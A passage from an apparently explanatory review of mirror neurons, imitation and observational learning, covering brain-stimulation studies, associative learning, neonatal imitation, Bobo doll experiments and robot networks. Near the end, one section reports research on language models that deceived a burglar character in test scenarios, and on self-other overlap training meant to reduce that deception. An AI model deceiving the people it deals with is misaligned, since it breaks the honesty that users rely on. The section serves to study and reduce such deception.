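Pierre Jacob and Marc Jeannerod raised a more basic problem in 2005. The same movement can serve many intentions. *Learning to understand others' actions* gives the example of a person raising a hand, who could be hailing a taxi or swatting a wasp. If the movement is the same in both cases, an observer who simulates it learns how it would feel to raise a hand but not why the person raised it.

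Supporters reply that the movements are not quite the same. Patri, Cavallo and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Disruption of the Inferior Parietal Lobule*, filmed people reaching for a bottle in order to drink from it or to pour from it. They described each reach with 64 measurements, including the height of the wrist and the opening of the hand at different moments. They then fitted a formula of the form

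p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w·k))

where k is the list of measurements for a trial, w is a list of weights, b is a constant and p is the probability that the first of two clips shows a reach to drink. With the right weights, the formula identified the intention on every trial. The perfect score may flatter the method, since the films showed only 60 different reaches and a formula with 64 weights has a great deal of freedom to fit them. But it supports the idea that the movements contain clues to the intention.

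People made little use of those clues. Sixteen observers watched pairs of clips and said which one showed the reach to drink (or to pour). They were right about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The first set of weights had shown which details of the movement reveal the intention. The researchers then fitted the formula to the observers' choices to get a second set, which shows the details the observers relied on.

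The observers also did the task after 40 seconds of magnetic stimulation. Stimulating the left inferior parietal lobule reduced their performance to a level statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Their choices still depended on details of the movement, but the weight they gave each detail corresponded less closely to how much it revealed about the intention. Stimulation did not significantly affect a separate group of 19 people, who judged which reach raised the wrist higher. The left inferior parietal lobule therefore seems to help people link how a movement looks to its purpose.

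This partly answers Jacob and Jeannerod. The observers knew that the only options were drinking and pouring, and still did little better than chance. Someone watching a stranger reach for a bottle in a kitchen also has to work out what the options are, and probably learns more from an empty glass on the table than from the height of the stranger's wrist. The experiment also doesn't show whether mirror neurons or other parietal cells are responsible. Patri and colleagues found no significant effect when they stimulated the inferior frontal gyrus, but their target was further forward than the one Thompson and colleagues used, so the result doesn't settle whether the frontal mirror area is involved.

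The commentary *Understanding intentions from actions* describes other experiments, by Tidoni and colleagues, that did find a frontal effect. People watched actions that were either honest or meant to deceive, and the movements differed slightly between the two. Stimulating the left inferior frontal gyrus made observers worse at telling them apart. Stimulating the left temporo-parietal junction, part of a network that people use to think about others' beliefs and wishes, did not have this effect. The frontal stimulation had not simply made it harder to see, because performance on a control task of similar difficulty did not get worse. However, it may have made it harder to pick up the fine differences in movement that the judgement depended on, which would fit Heyes and Catmur's view that mirror areas do low-level processing.

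Mirror areas seem to contribute little to identifying an action's purpose when the movement itself gives no clue to it. Thompson and colleagues repeated their hand task in a brain scanner, using the same photographs for questions about actions and about purposes. Mirror areas responded widely when people identified the action. When people identified the purpose, the researchers found no independent response in mirror areas, but they did find responses in areas that were also active when the participants thought about other people's minds.

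### Which comes first

The rival accounts differ on why watching an action activates the motor system. In Gergely Csibra's account, which *The affordance-matching hypothesis* summarises, the observer first guesses the goal from the situation, including where the actor is looking and what the observer already knows about the actor. The motor system then works out how the observer would achieve that goal. If the result matches what the actor does, the guess was probably right. This would explain why the mirror neurons in the screen experiment could fire for a grasp the monkey didn't see, since the monkey knew there was an object to take.

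Gregory Hickok gives the motor system a smaller role. He argues that people understand actions through visual and temporal areas of the brain, and that motor activity follows because they have learned to associate seeing an action with doing something. Vannuscorps and Caramazza cite a finding that fits both his account and Csibra's. When people born without arms watch hand actions, areas that control their mouth and legs become active. They have no hand commands to match, so their brains seem to prepare another way of doing the same thing, which they could do only after recognizing the action.

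The location of more abstract knowledge about actions also favours a visual account. *Visual adaptation dominates bimodal visual-motor action adaptation* cites experiments on actions such as opening a bottle and opening a box. In these experiments, the lateral occipitotemporal cortex, a largely visual region towards the back and side of the brain, responded to what such actions have in common, but the ventral premotor cortex did not.

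A third account, by James Kilner and colleagues, uses predictive coding, the idea that the brain constantly predicts its own input and corrects itself when it is wrong. Here too the observer starts with a guess about the goal. As *The contribution of brain sub-cortical loops* explains, the brain then predicts the motor commands that would achieve that goal, and from those commands how the movement should look. If the movement looks different, the error passes back and changes the guess. In the raised-hand example, an approaching taxi makes hailing the more likely guess, but a quick flapping motion could overturn it. The motor system therefore helps interpret the action but can't do so alone.

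Experiments on prediction give this account some support. Keysers and colleagues describe an experiment in which stimulating football players' premotor cortex made them worse at predicting where a ball would go from watching the kick. In another experiment, weak electrical currents that raised activity in the inferior frontal cortex made people better at predicting which of two objects a hand would reach for, and currents that lowered it made them worse. These predictions cover only a few hundred milliseconds, and Keysers and colleagues suspect that people use very different mechanisms to predict what someone will do in the longer term. Csibra's account also gives the motor system a role in prediction, so the results are mainly evidence against the view that the motor system contributes nothing.

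Mirror neuron researchers have also moved away from direct matching. Pomper and colleagues suggest that the cells represent the pursuit of a goal from the observer's own viewpoint, which might prepare the observer to step in or learn from the other's attempt. Bonini and colleagues now describe a "mirror mechanism" made up of many cell types, and consider it more flexible than the original discovery suggested. This mechanism fits the newer recordings better than direct matching does, but its many parts make it harder to test.

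### Copying the form of a movement

Heyes and Catmur are much more positive about imitation. They find strong evidence from patients, brain stimulation and imaging that mirror areas play a causal role in copying the form of body movements, meaning how body parts move relative to one another.

*Utility of TMS to understand the neurobiology of speech* describes one of the clearest experiments, by Heiser and colleagues. Participants pressed keys, either copying key presses they saw another person make or following a cue that showed where to press. Repeated magnetic pulses to the back part of the left inferior frontal gyrus made them worse at copying but not at following the cue. Pulses to the occipital cortex, at the back of the brain, affected neither. Because the finger movements were the same in both conditions, the pulses must have disrupted the step from seeing a movement to making it,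 rather than finger control. That step is the correspondence problem in a very simple form.

Studies of patients with brain damage give similar results. Keysers and colleagues cite patients with damage to a parietal region that includes the somatosensory cortex. These patients had difficulty imitating actions even with the hand on the same side as the injury. Weakness is an unlikely explanation, because that hand depends mainly on the undamaged half of the brain.

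The most direct evidence on learning comes from songbirds. Young birds listen silently to an adult's song and practise it later. Some of their premotor neurons are active both when they sing and when they hear singing. Researchers used light to switch off premotor activity while the young birds listened but not while they practised, and the birds learned the song much less well. This shows that premotor activity during the demonstration can matter for later copying. But the method did not switch off only mirror neurons. Birds can also hear their own song and compare it with the adult's, whereas people can't make this comparison by sight for opaque acts such as facial expressions, because they can't see their own.

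The connection with imitation also inspired the "broken-mirror" theory of autism, which holds that poorly functioning mirror neurons cause autistic people's difficulties with imitation and social life. Heyes and Catmur report that researchers have found no support for it using either behavioural or brain measures. Press, Richardson and Bird (2010), in *Intact imitation of emotional facial actions in autism spectrum conditions*, found that autistic adults had the usual automatic tendency to copy angry and surprised faces. Chan and Han (2020), in *Differential mirror neuron system (MNS) activation during action observation*, combined 20 imaging studies covering 284 autistic participants and found more activity than usual in several mirror areas, where a simple version of the theory would predict less. They still concluded that the system was impaired, but higher activity could also reflect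 greater effort or attention. The review *The Long and Winding Road to Understanding Autism* (2025) still presents disrupted mirroring as a possible cause of social difficulties.

Hickok pointed out in a 2009 critique that macaques, the animals in which researchers discovered mirror neurons, are poor imitators, which is a problem for any attempt to explain imitation by mirror neurons alone. The encyclopedia article *Mirror neuron* notes that adult macaques do not seem to learn by imitation, although newborns may copy some human facial movements. The objection does not refute direct matching as a theory of understanding, since a monkey could understand a grasp without copying it. Mirror neurons could still be necessary for imitation without being sufficient. But if a macaque can have them and still not learn a new skill by watching, people must have something more that lets them do so. Heiser's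 study does not show what it is, because the participants already knew how to press a key.

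## How the link between seeing and doing is learned

Someone who copies a key press already has a link between the sight of a moving finger and the command that moves her own. Resemblance alone can't create that link, because she feels her own movement but only sees the other person's.

Opaque acts, such as facial expressions, are harder to match. A baby that sticks out its tongue feels the movement but can't see it, and only sees the movement when its mother does the same. The baby can't tell that these are the same act just by comparing the feeling with the image, so it must either be born with a way of matching them or learn to do it.

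### Learning by association

Heyes (2010) argues in *Where do mirror neurons come from?* that mirror neurons acquire the link between seeing and doing by association, the process through which a dog comes to salivate at a sound that regularly precedes food. She calls the theory associative sequence learning. Neurons in the superior temporal sulcus, a groove along the side of the brain, respond to the sight of particular acts, and neurons in premotor and parietal areas fire when the animal performs an act. At first the connections between the two sets are weak and unsystematic, so a neuron that responds to the sight of a precision grip might connect to motor neurons for both a precision grip and a whole-hand grip.

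Each time a monkey makes a precision grip and watches its own hand, the visual neuron and the motor neuron for that grip fire together, and the connection between them grows stronger. Eventually the motor neuron becomes a mirror neuron, meaning that the sight of the grip is enough to activate it, even when the hand belongs to someone else.

Firing together is not sufficient, because associative learning also requires one event to predict the other. For a baby closing its hand, the condition is

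P(sees a hand close | closes its hand) > P(sees a hand close | does not close its hand)

where P stands for probability and the bar means "given that". Suppose the baby sees a hand close nine times out of ten when it closes its own, and one time in ten otherwise. The link will grow. If a ceiling fan is always in view, the baby also sees the fan whenever it closes its hand, but it sees the fan just as often when it doesn't, so no link forms.

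In this process, the learner only needs to experience the sight and the feel of an act together often enough. The two do not have to resemble each other, and the learner never compares them, so the theory avoids the correspondence problem.

Babies can get that experience for their hands by watching themselves, but for their faces they need a mirror or another person. *Mirror neurons: From origin to function* (Cook, Bird and colleagues, 2014) cites studies in which carers imitated infants about once a minute during face-to-face interaction. Dancing, sport and other synchronised activities also let people see a movement while making it. Sounds can connect seeing and making a movement indirectly. If a baby hears the same smack when it moves its own lips and when it watches its mother move hers, it can link the two movements through the sound.

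The theory also accounts for several odd findings about mirror neurons. Some fire when the monkey performs one act and when it sees a different one, such as when it grasps food and when it sees a person put food down. A monkey that regularly takes food after someone puts it down would learn to link those two acts. Cook and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the parietal neurons that fired differently depending on whether a person was going to eat an object or place it in a container. The container was in view only when the person was going to place the object, so the neurons could have been responding to it as a cue for which of two learned links applied, without representing anyone's intention. Rats learn to use context in this way. In one experiment, a tone made them expect a shock in a chamber that smelled of coconut and food in a chamber that smelled of aniseed.

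### An inborn match, or a guided one

The main rival is what Cook and colleagues call the genetic account. It holds that ancestors of monkeys and humans who were more disposed to develop mirror neurons understood others better and left more offspring, so the disposition spread. Experience may help the neurons mature, but in this view inheritance accounts for most of the match between seeing and doing. If so, some matching should appear before a baby has had much chance to learn, and unusual experience should not easily disrupt it.

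Other theories combine learning with genetic guidance. Marco Del Giudice and colleagues suggested in 2009 that infants inherit a tendency to look at their own moving hands, which gives them the paired experience they need. Cook and colleagues accept this as long as the tendency evolved to help infants control their hands, but they see no evidence that it evolved to produce mirror neurons. Michael Arbib and colleagues proposed that the learning itself is specialized, having evolved from a more general kind to support the understanding of actions. Another proposal is that people learn the match for hands but are born with most of it for faces. If so, training should change responses to faces less than responses to hands. Cook and colleagues said in 2014 that nobody had tested this.

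Their article appeared with commentaries from other researchers, some of whom disagreed with it. Oberman, Hubbard and McCleery (2014) argued that associative learning alone could not explain how the human mirror system evolved and persists.

### Reversing the link

If the link between seeing an action and doing it comes from experiencing the two together, then pairing the sight of one action with doing another should link those two. Catmur, Walsh and Heyes (2007), in *Sensorimotor Learning Configures the Human Mirror System*, tested this with two finger movements. They sent magnetic pulses into people's motor cortex while they watched a hand move either its index finger or its little finger sideways, and measured the twitch in the muscle that moves each finger. As in Fadiga's 1995 study, watching a finger move normally increases the twitch in the observer's muscle for the same finger.

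The researchers screened 44 people, kept the 16 who showed this effect most clearly, and assigned them at random to two groups. One group practised making the movement they saw. The other did "counter-mirror" training, moving the index finger when they saw a little finger move, and vice versa. Each person completed 864 trials in about 90 minutes. The counter-mirror group got faster with practice, averaging 493 milliseconds in the first block of trials and 415 in the last, while the group that made matching movements averaged 275.

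A day later, the effect had reversed in the counter-mirror group. Watching an index finger move now increased the twitch in the little-finger muscle more than watching a little finger move did. The other group's responses had not changed. Both groups had seen and made each movement equally often, so the difference must have come from how the seen and made movements were paired. Choosing people with the clearest effect could have made it shrink on retesting, but that would have happened in both groups.

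Other experiments found similar flexibility. Heyes describes one in which people made hand movements while watching feet, and foot movements while watching hands. Premotor and parietal areas normally respond more to the sight of hands, but after this training they responded more to feet. Cook and colleagues describe another in which people opened and closed a hand in time with a robotic pincer for about 50 minutes. A day later, the pincer prompted as much automatic imitation as a human hand did. In *fMRI Evidence of 'Mirror' Responses to Geometric Shapes*, people learned to respond to particular coloured shapes with hand movements, such as making a fist or pointing. Brain scans afterwards suggested that the same groups of neurons responded to a shape and to the movement paired with it.

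One objection is that the training taught people a rule ("if index, then little") and left the mirror response intact. Barchiesi and Cattaneo (2013), in *Early and late motor responses to action observation*, raised this possibility after finding that training affected people's responses only from 320 milliseconds after the observed movement began. An effect that late is consistent with signals passing through brain areas that store rules. Cavallo and colleagues (2013), in *Timecourse of mirror and counter-mirror effects measured with transcranial magnetic stimulation*, measured the twitches at the times when the ordinary mirror effect appears. According to Cook and colleagues, Cavallo's team found the reversed effect from 200 milliseconds, as early as anyone had recorded mirror responses. That makes the indirect route less likely, although the team included Heyes and Catmur, and the two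 studies measured different things.

The experiments show that adults' links between seeing and doing can change quickly, which is a problem for a theory in which evolution protects those links from change. They don't show how the links first formed. A driver can adapt to the other side of the road in an afternoon, but this doesn't show how she learned to drive. Heyes accepts that the training results are not conclusive on this point.

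### Monkeys that watched people use tools

The closest evidence from single neurons comes from monkeys that had often watched people handle objects with a stick or pliers and had then grasped the objects themselves. In 2005, Pier Francesco Ferrari and colleagues found neurons in these monkeys that fired both when the monkey saw the tool being used and when it grasped something with its own hand or mouth.

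Macaques are very unlikely to have evolved a specific response to pliers, so experience must have shaped these responses. But these monkeys had both seen more tool use and had more chance to pair it with their own grasps than the monkeys in earlier experiments, which had responded to tools weakly or not at all. The study can't separate the effects of these two kinds of experience. Heyes proposed a stricter test in which experimenters would reward a monkey for making a whole-hand grip whenever it sees a precision grip, and record whether its mirror neurons switch accordingly. In 2014 Cook and colleagues knew of no systematic experiment of this kind in monkeys. Heyes, in *A new approach to mirror neurons* (2013), also suggested training rodents, which are cheaper to keep and capable of associative learning. Experimenters could then check whether animals with mirror neurons for an act are better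 at recognising or copying it.

### Do newborns imitate?

Newborns have had almost no chance to connect the sight of a facial movement with the feeling of making it, so if they imitate faces, learned association can't fully explain how. In 1977 Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that babies two to three weeks old copied adults who stuck out their tongues, opened their mouths or pushed out their lips. The finding became one of the main arguments that the link between seeing and doing is inborn.

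Later results were much less consistent. Cook and colleagues counted the published experiments that tested whether infants made a gesture more often after seeing it than after seeing a different one. Positive reports clearly outnumbered negative ones only for sticking out the tongue. Babies also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and lively music, so they may do it whenever something excites them. Newborn macaques were similarly inconsistent. Of five actions tested at four ages, they matched only sticking out the tongue and lip-smacking, and only on the third day after birth.

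In 2016 Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues published a larger test, *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans*. They tested the same 106 infants at one, three, six and nine weeks of age, using nine gestures and sounds made by an adult and two movements of objects. The infants did not reliably copy any of them. Meltzoff and other researchers replied in 2018 that the procedure had made imitation hard to detect, and that their reanalysis of the data showed infants copying tongue protrusion. Oostenbroek's team disputed this.

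*Does Neonatal Imitation Exist?* (2021), by Jacqueline Davis and colleagues, then combined 336 results from earlier studies. On average, infants appeared to imitate, with a fairly large effect of 0.68 standard deviations. But the size of the effect varied greatly, and the best predictor of it was which research group had done the study. Some groups may have used better methods, or some may have made choices in testing and analysis that favour a positive result. The evidence is too weak to support an inborn system for matching many different acts, though it doesn't exclude a narrow inborn response involving the tongue.

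The evidence that learning matters is better for later infancy. Cook and colleagues cite a study in which babies who were quicker at associative learning at one month old were better imitators eight months later. In a study of two-year-old twins, differences in how well children imitated were due more to their environment than to their genes. Neither study rules out an inborn tendency that guides learning, such as a tendency to watch one's own hands.

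### Networks that learn from pairs

Engineers can also study what paired experience can do in artificial networks, where they control every pair the network receives. A 2002 model by Erhan Oztop and Michael Arbib learned to recognise grasps from the sight of its own hand approaching objects. In 2019 Hangxin Liu and colleagues used a method inspired by mirror neurons to teach a robot to open medicine bottles. The robot reproduced the effects of a person's hand forces without copying the shape of the hand.

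Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied Representation Alignment with Mirror Neurons*, used two networks. The first takes a video of a simulated robot arm doing a task as input and identifies the instruction the robot was following, such as "open the top drawer". The second controls the arm. From an instruction and colour and depth images from several cameras, it computes the gripper's next position and whether the gripper should be open or closed.

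Each network turns its input into a long list of numbers, called a representation, before it produces an answer. The researchers first trained the two networks separately and froze them. They then trained a linear conversion for each network to map its representations into a shared space. Given a representation from one network, they could find the matching one from the other more than 60% of the time. The networks had learned similar representations although nobody had trained them to match, perhaps because both had to track the same objects and movements.

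The team then trained both networks together and rewarded them for agreeing. They used a contrastive loss, which pulls matching representations together and pushes the others apart. For a batch of B pairs, with uᵢ for the watched act and eᵢ for the performed act in pair i, it is

L_align = −(1/2B) Σᵢ [ log( exp(s(uᵢ, eᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(uᵢ, eⱼ)/τ) ) + log( exp(s(uᵢ, eᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(eᵢ, uⱼ)/τ) ) ]

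Here s is a similarity score that equals 1 when two representations point in the same direction, and τ, a constant set at 0.1, controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. The first fraction is the probability of picking the right performed act for a watched one, and the second is the probability of picking the right watched act for a performed one. With two pairs in a batch, if right partners score 0.9 and wrong ones 0.1, each probability is about 0.9997 and the loss is close to zero. If right and wrong partners score the same, each probability is one half and the loss is about 0.69. The full training objective adds half of this alignment loss to the two networks' ordinary losses.

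Across 18 tasks, the video network's accuracy at identifying instructions rose from 71.6% to 74.9%, and the robot's success rate rose from 85.3% to 88.8%. The robot improved most at sorting shapes, from 49.3% to 66.7%, but its success rate at screwing in a light bulb fell from 92% to 88%. It had no room to improve at closing a jar, which it could already do every time. Some of the improvement may have nothing to do with mirroring. The video network had already trained on a large collection of other videos, and alignment may have passed on to the robot some of what the network had learned about how objects look.

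The experiment also avoids most of the correspondence problem, because the arm in the videos is the same kind of arm that the second network controls. In the main experiment, the researchers paired a watched act with a performed act if both were labeled with the same instruction, even if the objects were in different places. A baby gets its pairs from timing, as when it sees its hand close at the moment it closes it. When the researchers took pairs from the same episode, which is closer to the baby's situation, the robot succeeded 88.1% of the time.

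In *Conditional Neural Processes for Self-Supervised Goal Discovery in Action Imitation* (2026), Fedozzi, Nagai and colleagues used a simulated robot's observations of itself to pair seeing with doing. They started from a 2022 model, inspired by the mirror system, that receives images from the robot's own viewpoint together with its joint angles. The network received between one and five moments of a movement and had to predict the image and joint angles at other moments. It received no label for whether the arm was going to grasp an object or push it somewhere else.

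To test whether the network had learned this anyway, the researchers froze it and trained a small classifier on its representations. The classifier could not use the representations of a comparison network that only reconstructed what it had already seen. With the 2022 model, it could tell the two acts apart, but only after the model had seen the end of the movement, when the result was visible. Adding attention, which lets a network give some moments more weight than others, let the classifier distinguish the acts from the early part of the movement too. Learning to predict therefore seems to lead a network to represent where a movement is heading. But there was one arm and only two possible acts, so the "goal" here is a choice between two familiar outcomes, and the network was never shown anyone else's movements.

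In both projects, the networks learned a mapping between what a body looks like and what it does. Neither the mapping nor the training that produced it makes a robot copy what it sees. When Zhu and colleagues tested their robot, they gave it camera images and an instruction but no demonstration. People don't copy every act they see either, so something besides the link between seeing and doing must determine when they copy.

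### Would a shared code make AI care?

Some AI safety researchers hope that AI systems would be kinder or more honest if they represented themselves and others in the same way. In a master's dissertation, *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, Wyrick (2025) trained small networks on Frog and Toad, a game designed to encourage cooperation. Wyrick compared each network's activity in pairs of situations, including ones where either character was in distress, and devised an index of how strongly and consistently the same units responded. Shared responses appeared when the network was a suitable size and the two characters' fortunes depended on each other. Wyrick suggests that a network with too much capacity can memorise each situation separately, while a smaller one has to reuse the same units.

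Wyrick describes the shared units as part of "empathy-like circuits" that support cooperation. But the networks were trained with supervised learning on examples that already contained the right moves. In a game where distress on either side often calls for action, a unit that responds to both is an efficient way to store the rules. Such a unit wouldn't necessarily make the network helpful in a game where helping brings no benefit.

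*Against empathy-by-default* (Byrnes, 2024) disputes Beren Millidge's argument that empathy arises naturally in brains that learn to predict reward. Millidge reasons that if "I am eating" and "you are eating" have similar representations, the good feeling about one should spill over to the other. Byrnes replies that tofu and feta look alike and both go on a fork, yet someone who loves tofu and hates feta can easily keep the feelings apart, because the two foods taste different and the brain learns from that. "I am eating tofu" and "Ahmed is eating tofu" also have different consequences, since only the first fills my stomach, so any spillover should vanish as soon as the brain learns the difference.

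Byrnes accepts that the representations overlap, and thinks the overlap could be part of whatever mechanism makes people care about each other. But the ability to imagine someone else's experience can serve any motive, including a torturer's. If he is right, a lasting motive to care has to come from something other than this ability.

In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) tried to increase the overlap directly. They drew on findings that people who have performed extreme acts of altruism show more overlap between self and other in a brain area involved in empathy, and that people with psychopathic traits show less when they see others in pain. These findings are correlational, so they don't show that more overlap would make anyone more honest.

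The researchers gave language models pairs of nearly identical prompts. In one, the model itself plans to steal an item and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, a burglar called Bob plans to steal it and the model has to suggest a room to Bob. For each pair they recorded the model's internal activity at one layer and trained it to reduce the difference,

L = (1/n) Σₖ (a_self,k − a_other,k)²

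where a_self and a_other are the lists of n activity values for the two prompts. The training never told the model which room to name.

In the test, the model is in a house with Bob, and both want to steal the same expensive object. Only the model knows which of two rooms the object is in. Bob asks the model which room to go to, and the model counts as deceptive if it sends him to the room with the cheap object. The team also wrote two scenarios that were not part of the training, a treasure hunt and an escape room.

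| Deceptive answers | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 27B | CalmeRys 78B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Before training, with a request to be honest | 73.2% | 100% | 100% |
| After overlap training | 17.3% | 9.4% | 2.7% |
| Treasure hunt, after training | 99.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Escape room, after training | 59.2% | 6.6% | 0.5% |

Before training, all three models deceived Bob almost every time in the two new scenarios, so the method carried over well in the larger models but hardly at all to Mistral's treasure hunt. The larger models also lost a little general ability; Gemma's score fell from 8.8 to 8.4 on a ten-point benchmark. Mistral's starting deception rate seems to depend on the details of the test, since the abstract on the NeurIPS website gives a fall from 95.2% to 15.9% for the same model.

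The drop in deceptive answers is large, but the model may have learned to ignore who was asking and always name the room with the valuable object. That would earn a perfect score for honesty but would also help a burglar, so the test is weak evidence about whether the model cares what happens to anyone. Byrnes's argument also gives reason to doubt that the change would last, because later training on tasks where the difference between self and other matters could make the representations diverge again. The experiments did not test this.

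The most practical objection is that an assistant needs to distinguish itself from the user. Someone who asks for a coffee wants the assistant to bring it to them, not get one for itself. Carauleanu and colleagues checked for this kind of confusion with a scenario in which Bob and the model had seen the same object in different places. After training, Mistral and Gemma still answered correctly every time when asked where Bob thought the object was, and CalmeRys did so 95.2% of the time. The models could still tell Bob's beliefs from their own. But they didn't have to act on what Bob wanted when they had been given a different goal, which is closer to the coffee example.

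## What people copy when they watch, and what practice adds

A child who can match an adult's movements may not copy them. The child may learn an act without performing it, or try to get the result without using the adult's movements.

### Learned but not performed

The best-known experiments on learning by observation are psychologist Albert Bandura's "Bobo doll" studies. Bandura, Ross and Ross (1961) tested 72 nursery-school children aged three to five. One at a time, 24 sat making pictures while an adult across the room attacked a large inflatable doll. The adult sat on the doll and punched its nose, hit it on the head with a mallet, threw it in the air and kicked it. Another 24 children saw an adult play quietly with construction toys, and 24 saw no adult.

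The experimenter then frustrated each child by letting them start playing with attractive toys and then taking the toys away. Finally, the child spent 20 minutes in a different room, without the adult, where there was a smaller Bobo doll, a mallet and other toys.

All but two of the children who had seen the attack repeated some of its distinctive acts, which children who had not seen it rarely did. About a third also repeated the adult's harmless remarks, such as "He sure is a tough fella." According to Lumen Learning's *Other Types of Learning*, boys who had watched a man copied an average of 25.8 physically aggressive acts, while girls who had watched a man averaged 7.2. Each of these averages comes from only six children.

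The researchers counted only unusual acts as imitation because children may punch an inflatable doll without seeing anyone else do it. Ordinary punching was no more common among children who had seen the adult attack the doll. The adult's example clearly taught the children particular acts, but its effect on their general aggression was less consistent.

A child who didn't copy the adult might still have learned the acts. UTEP's *Albert Bandura* describes a 1965 experiment in which Bandura tested this. Children saw an adult attack the doll and then receive a reward, a punishment or neither. When they played freely afterwards, those who had seen the punishment copied less than the others. But when Bandura offered every child stickers and juice for each act they could reproduce, the three groups did equally well. Seeing the punishment had made children less willing to perform the acts without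 reducing how much they learned.

This was a problem for the theory that Neal Miller and John Dollard had put forward in 1941, in which an observer learns by performing the matching act and getting a reward for it. The children had learned before they did either. Bandura (1971), in *Social Learning Theory*, instead divides observational learning into four processes:

- **Attention:** the observer has to notice the parts of the act that matter.
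- **Retention:** the observer has to remember them, as images or in words. Someone who watches another person walk through a maze can store the route as "right, left, right, right, left".
- **Motor reproduction:** the observer has to turn the memory into movement.
- **Motivation:** the observer needs a reason to perform the act.

The 1965 experiment separated motivation from attention, retention and motor reproduction. It was an easy test of motor reproduction, because the children could already hit, sit and kick, and only had to combine these movements in a new way. Bandura acknowledges that people who lack the component skills will reproduce an act badly, however well they remember it.

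### Separating the movement from the result

The children with the Bobo doll were imitating, because they reproduced the form of the adult's acts. In most everyday tasks it is harder to tell imitation from emulation, so researchers use the two-action test. *Demonstration and Pantomime in the Evolution of Teaching* describes two-action experiments with an "artificial fruit", a box of food held shut by bolts that the demonstrator either poked or twisted. The first results suggested that children imitate and chimpanzees emulate, but later results were less clear.

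Both methods should involve the same part of the object. In *Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle-box solutions via social learning*, Bridges, MaBouDi and colleagues (2023) trained bees to open a box in one of two ways, and the bees that watched them adopted the same method. They mostly kept to it even after discovering the alternative. But one method used a red tab and the other a blue one, so an observer that was only drawn to the tab other bees had touched would have shown the same preference. With the artificial fruit, both methods use the bolt, so being drawn to the bolt can't explain why an observer pokes it rather than twists it.

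Another approach is to remove the demonstrator's movements with a "ghost" display, in which the object seems to move by itself, usually pulled by a hidden magnet or thread. An observer that learns as much from this as from a live demonstration doesn't need to see anyone's movements. *Social transmission of tool use and tool manufacture in Goffin cockatoos* used ghost displays in an experiment with 12 birds. Six saw a skilled cockatoo rake in food with a stick, and the other six saw the stick or the food move by itself. Three birds in the first group learned to use the tool, and none in the second did. The successful birds used different movements from the demonstrator's, so the researchers concluded that they had emulated the result. The live bird must still have contributed something, perhaps by holding the observers' attention.

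Researchers can also do the reverse and show the observer a movement it can't copy. In *Evidence for Emulation in Chimpanzees in Social Settings*, chimpanzees were given a peanut at the bottom of a tube too narrow for them to reach into. They could get it by carrying water in their mouths and spitting it into the tube until the peanut floated up. Some chimpanzees saw a demonstrator do this, and others saw a person pour water in from a bottle. Both demonstrations helped, with no difference between them. Seeing the water raise the peanut seems to have been enough, and the chimpanzees that saw the bottle worked out the spitting for themselves.

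### Copying steps that do nothing

Children often copy more than they need to. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* summarises the best-known experiment on this tendency, by Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten in 2005. A demonstrator pushed a stick into a hole in the top of a puzzle box, which achieved nothing, and then used the stick in a lower opening to get a reward. Young chimpanzees copied both steps when the box was opaque, but tended to skip the first when the box was transparent and they could see that the step was useless. Children aged three and four copied both steps with either box.

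Psychologists call the copying of useless steps over-imitation. One explanation is that children assume an adult's deliberate actions must be necessary, and another is that they copy for social reasons, to do things the "right" way or to be like the other person. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity* tested 94 children aged five to eight with familiar objects, so that the useless steps were easy to spot. The children copied many of these steps, including ones they themselves rated as silly. Older children copied more than younger ones, and they also copied more from a live demonstrator than from a video. These results support a social explanation for children of that age, but three-year-olds with an unfamiliar box may copy for different reasons.

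Babies seem more selective in a 2002 experiment by György Gergely and colleagues, which Subiaul describes. Infants aged 14 months watched an adult switch on a light by leaning forward and pressing it with her forehead. Some saw her do this with her hands free on the table, and others saw her do it while holding a blanket around herself as if she were cold. When her hands were free, 69% of the infants used their own heads, compared with 21% when her hands were busy. The researchers called this "rational imitation". On their account, the infants reasoned that the adult must have a reason for using her head if her hands were free, but had no choice if they were busy.

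Later experiments supported simpler explanations. In 2011, Markus Paulus and colleagues tested 95 infants and varied how easily they could match the adult's posture. An infant leaning forward needs to support itself with its hands, so it can copy an adult whose hands are on the table more easily than one who is clutching a blanket. Ease of matching the posture predicted copying better than whether the adult's action made sense. In 2012, Miriam Beisert and colleagues suggested that the blanket had distracted the infants. When they changed how noticeable the surroundings were in the two original conditions, the result reversed. Infants do copy more in some situations than others, but these experiments make it doubtful that this is because they judge whether the adult had a choice.

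Better evidence that children look beyond a movement to its goal comes from slightly older children. *The direct perception hypothesis* cites an experiment in which 18-month-olds saw an adult try and fail to do something, then completed the act themselves, although they had never seen the result. The simplest explanation is that they understood what the adult was trying to do, but they may also have worked out what to do from the object itself.

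### Repeating a choice or inferring a goal

Researchers have also written these strategies as equations and tested which ones predict people's behaviour. They use tasks in which the observer only has to choose an option, to avoid the correspondence problem.

In experiments by Najar, Bonnet and colleagues (2020), in *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation*, participants repeatedly chose between two symbols, one of which won points more often than the other. Between their own turns they saw what another player chose, but not whether that player won. The rule that best explained their behaviour was

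Q(d) ← Q(d) + α[1 − Q(d)]

where d is the option the other player chose, Q(d) is how good the observer expects that option to be, and α is a number between 0 and 1 for how much the observer learns from each demonstration. The arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old value. The 1 in the brackets stands for a win, so the observer treats the other player's choice as if it had paid off.

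If Q(d) starts at 0.2 and α is 0.3, one demonstration raises the value to 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.44. A second raises it to 0.61, and a third to 0.73. The observer now rates the option highly without having tried it or seen it rewarded.

Najar and colleagues compared this rule with two alternatives. The first, in which a demonstration affects only the observer's next choice, failed because the influence persisted over several choices. The second, in which the observer infers the demonstrator's preferences and uses them as a guide, predicted this lasting influence but fitted the data less well. The results held up in a further experiment with 302 people.

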